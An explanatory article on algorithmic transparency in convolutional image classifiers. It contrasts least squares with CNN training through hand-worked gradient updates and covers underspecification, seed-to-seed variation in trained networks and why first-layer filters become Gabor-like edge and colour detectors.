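# Algorithmic transparency and convolution filters: what is understood about how an image classifier learns, and what that leaves unexplained about its predictions

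## What does it mean to understand the learning procedure but not the prediction?

In machine learning, algorithmic transparency means understanding how a learning procedure builds a model from data and what kinds of relationship it can learn. In law and politics, the phrase means the public disclosure of algorithms by the companies and agencies that run them. Disclosure alone does not provide understanding. An engineer may have the full training program and every number in the finished model and still be unable to say why the model classified a particular photograph of a teapot as a kettle.

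The usual example is the convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of model that classifies images. People who train CNNs can predict with some confidence, before training begins, that the lowest layer will learn to detect edges. That alone does not let them explain why the trained network labels a particular image "kettle".

The learning procedure is everything the engineer settles before any data come in, namely the training algorithm and the architecture it trains. It takes a dataset and a random start and returns a trained model, a function with specific weights, which then returns a prediction for each image it is given. An earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's much-cited textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes this chain in a section called *Scope of Interpretability*: "An algorithm trains a model, which produces the predictions." Molnar asks a different question about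 each stage: how the learning procedure creates the model, how the trained model makes predictions in general, and why a particular input led to a particular prediction.

### The parts of a convolutional network

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A CNN takes in these raw numbers, transforms them in a series of convolutional layers, and passes the result through fully connected layers that turn it into a classification, as Molnar describes in the chapter *Learned Features*.

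A convolutional layer slides a filter, or kernel, across the image. The filter is a small grid of weights. One example has three rows, each with the weights −1, 0, 1. At each position, the layer multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Over a uniformly grey patch, the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch that brightens from left to right, with pixel values 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 in every row, each row contributes 0.8 and the sum is 2.4. A horizontal edge, dark above and bright below, gives 0 again because the values within each row are equal. This filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right, and anyone can work that out from its nine weights.

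The outputs of one filter at all positions form a grid called a feature map. A three-by-three filter that moves one pixel at a time over a 224-by-224-pixel image produces a 222-by-222 feature map. The filter uses the same nine weights at every position. The engineer builds this into the architecture before training, and training then determines which pattern the filter matches. A layer has many filters and therefore many feature maps, also called channels. A unit is one channel treated as a single detector or, in a fully connected layer, one neuron.

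The network then applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear transformation. The next layer's filters run over feature maps instead of pixels. If the first layer has 64 filters, a three-by-three filter in the second has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and reading them is no longer like looking at a small picture.

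The network outputs a class score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its prediction. During training, the loss measures how badly these scores fit the correct labels of the training images. The training algorithm changes the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss.

### Least squares, a procedure that people do understand

Least squares regression makes a good contrast, because all three of Molnar's questions have short answers there. Linear regression has been in use since the beginning of the nineteenth century, as Molnar recalls in the book's *Introduction*. Suppose that someone wants to predict the price of a flat from its floor area and its number of rooms. The model is a weighted sum:

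price = w₀ + w₁ × area + w₂ × rooms

The loss is the sum, over all flats in the data, of the squared difference between the true price and the predicted one. With the features in a matrix X (one row per flat, and a column of ones for the constant w₀) and the prices in a vector y, it reads

L(w) = ‖y − Xw‖²

The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. If no column of X is an exact linear combination of the others, it has a single lowest point, at w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Two analysts with the same data therefore get the same weights, whatever starting point they choose.

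The trained model then consists of three numbers, for example a constant of 50,000, 3,000 per square metre and −10,000 per room. For a flat of 80 square metres with three rooms, it predicts a price of 50,000 + 240,000 − 30,000 = 260,000. If the average flat in the data has 70 square metres and 2.5 rooms, its predicted price is 235,000. The first flat's prediction is 25,000 higher because the extra area adds 30,000 and the extra half-room subtracts 5,000. Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the third edition, that subtracting averages in this way gives the Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among its features.

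Even a model this simple can mislead. The negative weight on rooms applies to flats of equal area, where buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms, but it looks absurd if one forgets that area is held fixed. Molnar uses a similar example to show that each weight can only be interpreted together with the others. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a medical example in which the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

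The explanation of the 260,000 came from the fitted weights, not from the formula for the lowest point of the bowl. Someone who knew the formula but had not seen the weights could not explain the prediction for this flat. So algorithmic transparency is not enough to explain a prediction in least squares either, but this goes unnoticed because the trained model is small enough to understand by reading its weights.

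### What authors have meant by algorithmic transparency

Molnar's definition of algorithmic transparency in *Scope of Interpretability* concerns how an algorithm learns a model from data and what kinds of relationships it can learn. His example is the CNN. Someone who can explain that the algorithm learns edge detectors and filters in the lowest layers understands how the algorithm works, but not the specific model that results or how it makes individual predictions. Molnar adds that this understanding requires knowledge only of the algorithm, not the data. His example doesn't really meet that condition, because a network trained only on blank images would have no edges to learn from. Anyone who predicts edge detectors is therefore relying on some knowledge of what photographs are like.

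The current edition no longer includes algorithmic transparency as a heading in its overview of the field. *Methods Overview* sorts approaches by whether they make the entire model, parts of it, or its individual predictions interpretable. It covers the features that a network learns under methods applied after training. The book now treats these features as something a person looks for in the trained network instead of something a person can describe beforehand, which is arguably safer.

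Lipton divides transparency into three levels. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training algorithm. Linear models have it because people understand the shape of the error surface (the bowl above) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. Lipton argues that deep learning lacks it because, although its optimisation procedures are powerful, people do not understand how they work and cannot guarantee beforehand that they will work on a new problem.

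A model can easily be transparent at one level but not another. Lipton denies that linear models are inherently interpretable, since one with a great many features may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A least squares model with ten thousand features is still fully algorithmically transparent, because its error surface is a bowl with one lowest point, just as it is in two dimensions, but nobody can simulate the model.

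Survey papers give "algorithmic transparency" another meaning. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, keep Lipton's three names but explain algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to any given output. This definition concerns the trained model and leaves out how training behaves. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, use the term the same way and illustrate it with nearest-neighbour classification, an easily understood procedure that finds the stored example most similar to the new one and copies its label.

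Both surveys then justify their verdict on neural networks with facts about training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite the opaque loss landscape of deep networks and the need to approximate a solution by heuristic methods, and Belle and Papantonis argue in much the same way. But the loss landscape concerns which weights training might reach. Once training is over, the network computes its output from an input by a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, which would be the same however those weights had been found. The surveys conflate the question of whether we understand how training finds the weights with the question of whether we understand how the trained network makes a prediction. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which question an author is answering each time the term "algorithmic transparency" appears.

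### Three things one may know about a learning procedure

Molnar offers the CNN as his example of understanding an algorithm, but a few lines later he ranks least squares high in transparency and deep learning lower, because it is not clear exactly how deep learning works. Lipton goes further and says that deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency altogether. A person can understand CNN training in one respect and not in another. They may know the rule for each training step, the kind of detector that results, or where training will end, and knowing one of these does not imply knowing the others.

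The rule of each step is public and short. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write it as

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η∇L(θ⁽ᵗ⁾)

where θ is the list of all weights, t counts the steps, η is a small step size, and ∇L is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they remark, and experimenters can record every weight, gradient and loss value along the way. In this respect a CNN and a regression are on a level. An analyst who fits the flat prices by gradient descent, without using the closed formula, applies the very same rule.

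When Molnar mentions edges, he credits people with knowing the kind of detector that training produces. This knowledge covers a type of outcome across many training runs, but not which filter will match which orientation, how many filters will respond to colour, or what the later layers will do with any of them. The counterpart in least squares is knowing that the result will be a weighted sum with one weight per feature. That form is certain because the procedure can return nothing else. A CNN's architecture guarantees only that its filters will be small and will apply the same weights everywhere. It doesn't force those weights into the pattern of an edge, and people expect edges because they have seen them appear.

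Lipton's test concerns the third kind of knowledge, which is knowing where training ends. For least squares, the endpoint is unique and there is a formula for it. For a CNN, it is not unique, because swapping two filters in the first layer, along with the matching connections in the second, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. More seriously, different runs may also arrive at different functions. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat the changing weights as a dynamical system, like the weather or a population of animals. They trace the difficulty of understanding this system to its sensitivity to the initial weights, the feedback involved in training, and its sensitivity to the training data. Removing these properties would change how the networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity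 is irreducible.

The two papers from 2026 both accept that full access to the learning process has not produced an understanding of it. They disagree mostly about what "opacity" means. Simon and colleagues, who hold that the central challenge is complexity and not opacity, use the word to mean that something is hidden. Stein and Raidl, whose subject is opacity, use it to mean a lack of understanding that persists even when nothing is hidden, and they give complexity as its cause.

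Lipton's 2016 verdict is partly out of date. Simon and colleagues report that classical theory gives end-to-end guarantees for simple convex models, such as least squares, and that neural networks perform better than this theory can guarantee or explain. They hope instead for a theory that predicts coarse aggregate statistics of training, such as performance on test data, in the average case. There has been progress toward such a theory since Lipton wrote, but it does not prove that training will reach a particular set of weights, and Simon and colleagues do not aim to prove this.

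So Molnar and Lipton can both be right. Molnar's edge detectors are evidence that people know what kind of result the learning procedure produces, while Lipton's complaint is that they don't know its endpoint. Molnar's ranking of deep learning below least squares makes sense as a judgement on all three counts together.

Even a method that computed a CNN's exact final weights before training began would not explain its individual predictions, because it would only provide the list of weights that any engineer has once training ends. For this reason, Stein and Raidl distinguish learning opacity from prediction opacity, although they expect that reducing the first would help with the second. The flat-price model had two multiplications, but Molnar notes in *Methods Overview* that a single neural network prediction can involve millions, and that no human can follow the exact mapping from input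 to output.

### Functional, structural and run transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency differently, into three kinds. She sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or a user's lack of training, and considers what even the skilled people who build a system may not understand. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and input data.

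These three kinds of transparency do not match the three links of the chain one to one, because functional transparency covers both the learning procedure and the trained model. Creel explains in a note that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns, and that her term applies to both. A CNN can therefore have functional transparency at one link and lack it at the next. In least squares, people understand both algorithms, but in a CNN they know the learning algorithm's rule without knowing how the learned algorithm produces a classification.

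Structural transparency mainly concerns how the trained model works, and this is where Creel's analysis applies most strongly to neural networks. A map of the components and their relations helps explain ordinary software, but it explains little about a deep network because the components are so small, simple and numerous. Creel observes that someone with the weights and an image could trace the response of every neuron through the layers and so predict the classification. It would still be unclear why the network classified the image as it did, or how much each neuron had contributed.

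Run transparency can apply to training as well as to a single prediction, since a prediction is one run on one input and training is also a run, with its own data. Creel places LIME under functional transparency, even though it explains a single prediction, because it supplies the part of the decision rule relevant to that case. It does this by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input. She places pictures of what a network has learned under run transparency. Her example is a set of images that Google researchers produced for the class "dumbbell", in which the dumbbells had arms attached. The researchers learned from these images that somebody was usually holding the weight in the training photographs.

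Creel disagrees with the surveys about whether one kind of transparency implies another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest their levels, so that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. Creel argues that her three forms are independent, so a system may have any one of them without the rest. She also objects to treating successfully tracing one input to its output as transparency of the whole model, since the trace may have followed the easiest path through it. Conversely, a person can know the CNN's training rule and expect the edge detectors without being able to explain how the network arrived at "kettle".

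## How does backpropagation produce a filter, and what does it guarantee?

Each training step needs the gradient of the loss, which has one entry for every weight. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The computer could instead change each weight slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network to measure the change in the loss, but an image classifier may have millions of weights, so a single update would take millions of runs.

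### The gradient of a shared weight

In the forward pass, the computer runs a training image through the layers, stores the intermediate results, and compares the output with the correct label to get the loss. In the backward pass, it uses the chain rule to work from the loss back towards the image. If a weight changes a sum at rate 2, the sum changes the output at rate 3, and the output changes the loss at rate −0.5, then the weight changes the loss at rate 2 × 3 × (−0.5) = −3. Each layer reuses the rates already calculated for the layer above it, so one backward pass is enough for all the weights.

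Convolution adds a complication, because the same weight acts at every position. Take a filter with two weights that slides along a row of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. At position i it computes

sᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁

Let δᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with sᵢ. A change in w₁ alters all of these sums at once, so its effect on the loss is the total of its effects at every position:

∂L/∂w₁ = Σᵢ δᵢxᵢ and ∂L/∂w₂ = Σᵢ δᵢxᵢ₊₁

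For a filter of any size, the gradient of a weight is found by multiplying δ at each position by the number beneath the weight and adding up the products. A three-by-three filter has 222 × 222 = 49,284 positions on a 224-by-224-pixel image, so a greyscale image contributes 49,284 products to the gradient of each weight. Many of these products may be zero. Where the non-linear function has replaced a negative sum with zero, a slight change in the weights leaves the output at zero, so δ is zero.

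The formula is a sum of image patches, each multiplied by its δ. Each update makes the filter more like the patches where a larger response would lower the loss, and less like those where it would raise the loss. Under plain gradient descent, a trained first-layer filter is therefore its random initial values plus a weighted sum of patches from the training images. The formula alone does not imply that this sum will look like an edge.

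To reach the filters of lower layers, the backward pass also needs the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. For every position whose window covers the number, it multiplies that position's δ by the weight that lies on the number, then adds up the products. Without random starting weights, two filters in a layer could begin with identical weights and identical connections to the layer above. They would then have identical gradients and stay identical throughout training.

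### Two updates by hand

A network with one filter of two weights is enough to show the whole process. The network slides the filter over a signal of four numbers, replaces negative responses with zero, and adds up the three results. It is trained on a step signal (0, 0, 1, 1), with a target output of 1, and a flat signal (1, 1, 1, 1), with a target output of 0. The loss is half the squared error, summed over both signals. The step size is 0.1, and the weights start at (0.1, 0.2).

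In the step signal, the filter covers the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its responses are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, so the output is 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. In the flat signal, all three pairs are (1, 1) and each response is 0.3, so the output is 0.9, which is 0.9 too high. The loss is ½(0.25 + 0.81) = 0.53.

The backward pass multiplies each error by the rate at which the output changes with each weight. On the step signal, w₁ lies on a 1 at only one position, while w₂ lies on a 1 at two, so the rates are 1 and 2. On the flat signal, both rates are 3. The gradient is therefore

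∂L/∂w₁ = (−0.5 × 1) + (0.9 × 3) = 2.2

∂L/∂w₂ = (−0.5 × 2) + (0.9 × 3) = 1.7

Subtracting a tenth of each gives the new weights, 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12 and 0.2 − 0.17 = 0.03. The flat signal lowers both weights by the same amount. The step signal raises both, but it raises w₂ twice as much as w₁, and this difference leaves the weights with opposite signs. The filter now responds to a rise and outputs zero on a flat stretch, so it is the beginning of an edge detector.

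At the next update, the responses on the step signal are 0, 0.03 and −0.09, and the negative one is set to zero. The output is 0.03, which is 0.97 too low. The flat signal gives 0, as it should. Only the middle position of the step signal is still active, where w₁ multiplies a 0 and w₂ multiplies a 1. The gradient is therefore (0, −0.97), so w₁ does not change and w₂ rises to 0.03 + 0.097 = 0.127.

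| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output on step signal (target 1) | Output on flat signal (target 0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.530 |
| (−0.12, 0.03) | 0.03 | 0 | 0.470 |
| (−0.12, 0.127) | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.375 |

A third update takes the weights to about (−0.04, 0.294) and raises the loss slightly, to 0.393. The gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, so an update of finite size can overshoot. Over later updates, the weights zigzag towards (−1, 1) with smaller and smaller swings.

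### Many filters fit the same data

A filter has zero loss on both signals exactly when its second weight is 1 and its first weight is −1 or lower, so (−2, 1) fits as well as (−1, 1). The two weights then add up to zero or less, so the output on the flat signal is 0. On the step signal, only the middle pair gives a positive response, and that response is 1.

Which filter training produces depends on the starting weights. When training starts at (−2, 0.5), only w₂ ever has a non-zero gradient, so w₁ stays at −2. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the weights approach (−2, 1). When training starts at (−1, −0.5), it fails because the filter has no positive response to either signal. The gradient is zero, so the weights never change and the loss stays at 0.5.

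A new signal, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), has a step of half the height. The filter (−1, 1) responds with 0, 0.5 and 0, so its output is 0.5. The filter (−2, 1) responds with −0.5, 0 and −1, so its output is 0. With a cut-off at 0.25, the first filter would classify the signal as a step and the second would classify it as flat. Both are detectors for a rise from left to right, but (−1, 1) measures the size of the rise, while (−2, 1) gives a positive response only if the right-hand number is more than twice the left-hand one. The training data could not distinguish these two rules because its step signal rises from 0. Someone who knows the training algorithm, the architecture, all the data and the kind of detector that will result still can't predict the output for the new signal.

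D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. Their first example comes from epidemiology. In the early weeks of an epidemic, infections grow almost exponentially, at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the average duration of infection. Case counts from those weeks determine this difference, but not the transmission rate or the duration separately. In a simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early counts identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The initial guess for the duration determined which forecast the fitting procedure returned.

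### When least squares has a single answer

The least squares bowl has a single lowest point only if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Otherwise, the matrix XᵀX has no inverse and the bowl becomes a trough. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that many minima may then have the same loss.

Suppose every flat in the data has exactly 25 square metres per room. A model with weights of 3,000 per square metre and −10,000 per room then makes the same predictions on these flats as a model with weights of 2,600 per square metre and zero per room. For a new flat of 80 square metres with two rooms, and the same constant of 50,000, the first model predicts 270,000 and the second 258,000. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest weights, and other starting points generally lead to other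 solutions. When a model has more weights than training examples, as large neural networks usually do, there are always different sets of weights that give the same predictions on the training data.

So least squares can be underspecified too, but people can detect this before training by inspecting X. They can also write down the whole set of solutions, all of which predict the same value for any new flat with 25 square metres per room. Adding a small penalty on the size of the weights makes the solution unique again.

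None of this is guaranteed for a deep network in general, because its loss is non-convex. On a convex loss, any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. In the two-weight example, the gradient is zero at (−1, −0.5) even though other weights give a loss of 0, so the algorithm can get stuck even with a single filter followed by a simple non-linear function. Zhao notes that finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is computationally hard in general. In practice, gradient methods often fit very large networks to their training data, and theorists have worked hard to explain why.

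### What the proofs for very wide networks assume

The best-known explanation goes through least squares. Let r be the list of errors, prediction minus target, on the training examples. If the updates are so small that training is practically continuous, and the loss is half the squared error, the errors in least squares shrink according to

dr/dt = −XXᵀr

For a neural network, the same calculation gives

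dr/dt = −JJᵀr

where J has a row for each training example and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that example's prediction changes with that weight. The matrix JJᵀ goes by the name of neural tangent kernel. In least squares, X never changes. In a network, J depends on the current weights and changes with every update, which is where the difficulty lies.

The proofs that Zhao presents deal with this using an argument that looks circular but is valid. They assume that the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ stays above some positive number λ. Every combination of errors then shrinks at a minimum speed, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt). Because the loss falls this fast, the weights don't move far. In a sufficiently wide network, the change is spread over so many weights that each one barely moves, and J stays close to its initial value. This keeps the smallest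 eigenvalue above λ, as assumed. A sufficiently wide network with random starting weights and suitable scaling will therefore reach zero training error on a fixed dataset, provided that JJᵀ has no eigenvalue near zero at the start.

The two-weight example is far outside this regime. Its J starts with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 3), and one update changes them to (0, 1) and (0, 0) because the flat signal no longer activates the filter. The theorem does not cover this network, although training from (0.1, 0.2) succeeds.

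Zhao lists three limitations of these results. They may require extremely wide networks, they don't guarantee accuracy on new data without further assumptions, and they describe networks whose internal features barely change. The last limitation is the most serious here, because if the weights hardly move, a first-layer filter that starts as random noise remains random noise. Theorists can therefore guarantee convergence in this way only for networks that don't learn edge detectors.

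Simon and colleagues call the two regimes "lazy" and "rich", and illustrate them by repeating an experiment from 2019. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The architecture and task were the same in both cases, so the scaling factor, chosen before training, determined whether the network learned features.

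Theory for the rich regime consists of separate results for simplified models. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers can solve the training of deep networks exactly if they remove all the non-linear functions and choose suitable starting weights and data. Such networks learn stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Work published in 2025 describes how two-layer networks train when their non-linear function squares its input. Other results cover inputs drawn from a normal distribution, with targets that depend on only a few directions. Each model captures part of what happens in a real network, but as of April 2026 no unified framework had emerged.

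A proof that training converges would not determine the network's predictions either. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training the second layer is a least squares problem. In the limit where the number of neurons, the number of examples and the size of the input grow together, two networks with different random first layers have the same error on data like the training data. But a small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple that network's error while barely affecting the other. The behaviour on shifted inputs therefore depends on the random first layer, even though the optimisation is completely understood.

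### Retraining the same network sixty thousand times

Real networks vary in the same way when engineers repeat the training. Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. The model was a nine-layer residual network, a CNN with connections that skip over some layers. Jordan trained it 60,000 times for each of four lengths of training, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, the order of the images, and their random crops and flips.

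After 64 passes through the data, the networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. Results for some individual images varied much more between runs. The networks classified one image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. When Jordan compared pairs of networks after 128 passes, they gave different answers on 5.19% of the 10,000 test images. The two networks in a pair still have similar accuracy because the number of images that only the first gets right is about equal to the number that only the second gets right.

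In long training runs, Jordan found that varying one of the three sources of randomness while fixing the other two produced about as much variation in accuracy as varying all three. Varying only the starting weights, for example, gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for all three. Fixing all three seeds makes training deterministic, so it returns the same network every time, but a minute change to one weight is enough to produce a different network. Jordan kept the seed the same and multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start, and the resulting pairs of networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, almost as many as with entirely different seeds. This confirmed earlier work by Summers and Dinneen. By contrast, when Jordan repeatedly trained a weight-penalized linear model on the same photographs, its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points, as expected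 for a convex loss with a single minimum.

Jordan nevertheless argues that the variation is largely harmless. The luckiest seeds reach more than 95% on the test set, but training many networks and keeping the best one gains little. Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and looked at the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, they beat the average by only 0.02 points, and the network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average. The lucky networks got more of those particular images right by chance and were no better as classifiers. After subtracting the variance that comes from luck on individual images, Jordan estimates that accuracy on unlimited new data of the same kind would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points.

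The second part of the argument is that some variation is inevitable. Groups of networks trained in this way are approximately calibrated, which means that if 30 to 40% of the networks label each of a set of images "cat", then about 30 to 40% of those images really are cats. Jordan proves that, for tasks with two classes, calibration implies a variance in test accuracy of about

error rate / 2n

where n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by dividing the ten classes into two groups, and it predicted the observed spread very closely (R² = 0.996). With more than two classes, calibration implies only a lower bound. The intuition is that a photograph can be ambiguous given everything the network has learned, and a group of networks that always agreed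 on such photographs would be overconfident.

The argument is convincing for anyone comparing training methods or choosing a network for its average accuracy, but it does not help explain why one network misclassified one photograph. For the image that 36.2% of the networks get right, a perfect theory of the learning procedure might predict that percentage. It could not explain why a particular network gets the image wrong without following that network's own training run or examining its weights.

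### Equal accuracy and different behaviour on unfamiliar images

D'Amour and colleagues found much larger disagreement on harder tasks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, changing only the random seed between copies. Accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, yet two copies disagreed on 16.0% of the test images on average. On ObjectNet, a test set that shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, they disagreed on 50.9%. Part of this increase is due to the networks' lower accuracy on ObjectNet, 25.9%, because two networks that both misclassify an image can give different wrong answers.

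Jordan includes a proof by Jiang and colleagues that when a group of networks is perfectly calibrated, its rate of disagreement equals its error rate. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 copies err on 24.1% of the images but disagree on only 16.0%. They share more mistakes than perfectly calibrated networks would, so the proof's premise of perfect calibration does not hold exactly for them.

To test whether some copies are truly better than others, which disagreement rates do not show, D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the copies. On ImageNet, the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.203), much as in Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10. On ObjectNet, it was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002). The contrast was sharper on artificially damaged ImageNet photographs. Under heavy pixelation, average accuracy fell to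 19.7%, and the standard deviation across copies rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its value on clean images. A copy's accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

Jordan reports the same exception. Across 1,000 smaller residual networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs but 0.257 points for a test set of sketches. With that much variation, any 50 runs will on average contain a pair whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one point. Jordan connects this with an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which models depend more on their starting weights when new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. The two-weight filter shows how this can happen. The training signals don't constrain w₁ once it is low enough, so training from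 (−2, 0.5) leaves it at −2. The half-height step is the first input for which that value matters.

More data and larger models reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 versions of a much larger network first trained on 300 million images. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was 86.2%, and pairs of versions disagreed on 6.4% of the ImageNet test images and 25.3% of those in ObjectNet. All 30 versions started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the final stage of training, so these figures may understate how much such networks would vary if each were trained from scratch.

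The same team also examined two medical classifiers intended for real use. They compared ten versions of each, which differed only in the random weights at the start of the final training stage. For the classifier that identifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than over the whole test set. This was hard to attribute to sampling noise for only one skin type, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. The evidence is stronger for the classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its versions differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth.

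## Why do first-layer filters become edge and colour detectors?

Networks that differ only in their random seed have very similar first-layer filters, even though they classify many photographs differently. Most of these filters look like small patches of stripes or blobs of colour. They can be viewed directly because, unlike later filters, they have the same format as an image.

### Filters that can be drawn as pictures

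A first-layer filter has one weight for each colour channel of each pixel it covers, so an 11-by-11 filter over a colour photograph has 121 weights each for red, green and blue. To draw the filter, a program treats the three weights at each position as amounts of red, green and blue, and rescales them so that a weight of zero appears as mid-grey. The drawing also shows what the filter detects, because of all patches whose pixel values have the same sum of squares, the patch proportional to the weights gives the largest response.

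A second-layer filter over 64 feature maps cannot be drawn like this, because there is no natural way to turn its 64 weights at each position into one colour. A program could draw 64 separate grey pictures, but each would show how the filter uses another filter's output, not a pattern of light.

The best-known pictures of first-layer filters come from AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. It has five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels, for a total of 34,848 weights, or about 0.06% of the network. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes these filters as oriented edge and frequency detectors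 alongside colour-opponent blobs. A frequency detector responds to stripes of a certain width and direction. A colour-opponent blob responds positively to one colour, such as orange, and negatively to its opposite, such as blue. The filters developed these patterns even though the training algorithm only lowered the classification loss.

The striped filters resemble a mathematical function called a Gabor filter. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, write its basic form as

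ψ(x, y) = A e^(−(x² + y²)/2) cos(2πfx + φ)

The cosine is a wave of vertical stripes with frequency f, and the exponential makes the stripes fade away from the centre. A sets the strength, and the phase φ sets the position of the stripes. Shifting, rotating and stretching this pattern produces the whole family. With A = 1, f = 1/4 and φ = −π/2, the middle row of a three-by-three grid is about −0.61, 0, 0.61, and the rows above and below are each about −0.37, 0, 0.37. This is a softer version of the −1, 0, 1 filter that detects vertical edges. With φ = 0, the wave peaks at the centre, and the filter detects a bright line instead.

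Bertoni and colleagues trained a CNN on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and found that Gabor functions approximate its first-layer filters. They had designed the network to imitate the early visual system, with an extra single-filter layer before the usual first one, so it was not a standard classifier. Gabor functions are also an established model of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges and bars at a particular position and orientation.

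### Edge filters without labels

In the 1990s, researchers tried to explain why the visual cortex has such cells by studying the statistics of natural images. Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) tested this approach with an algorithm that learned from unlabelled image patches. The algorithm describes each patch as a sum of basis patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient, and adjusts the patterns to reduce the total of two terms. The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second penalizes every nonzero coefficient a, for example by log(1 + a²), so using a few patterns strongly gives a smaller penalty than using many weakly. Two coefficients of 1 give a penalty of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, while a single coefficient of √2, with the same sum of squares, gives log 3 ≈ 1.10. A description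 that uses few patterns is called a sparse code.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The vast majority of the patterns became localized, oriented and selective for a certain scale, like Gabor filters. They also ran the algorithm on artificial images, some built from isolated pixels and others from stripes that crossed the whole image, and in each case it learned the elements they had used to build the images. The edge-like patterns therefore came from the photographs and were not built into the algorithm.

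Principal component analysis, an older method, does not find edges because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. The first principal component is the pattern along which the patches vary most, and each later one captures the most remaining variation at right angles to those before it. For photographs, the components are roughly waves that fill the whole patch, from coarse to fine. An edge appears where many waves line up, but the correlations are not affected by this alignment. Randomly shifting a photograph's waves against each other, while keeping the same amount of each, produces noise with no edges. Olshausen and Field point out that the components of such images look identical to those of photographs.

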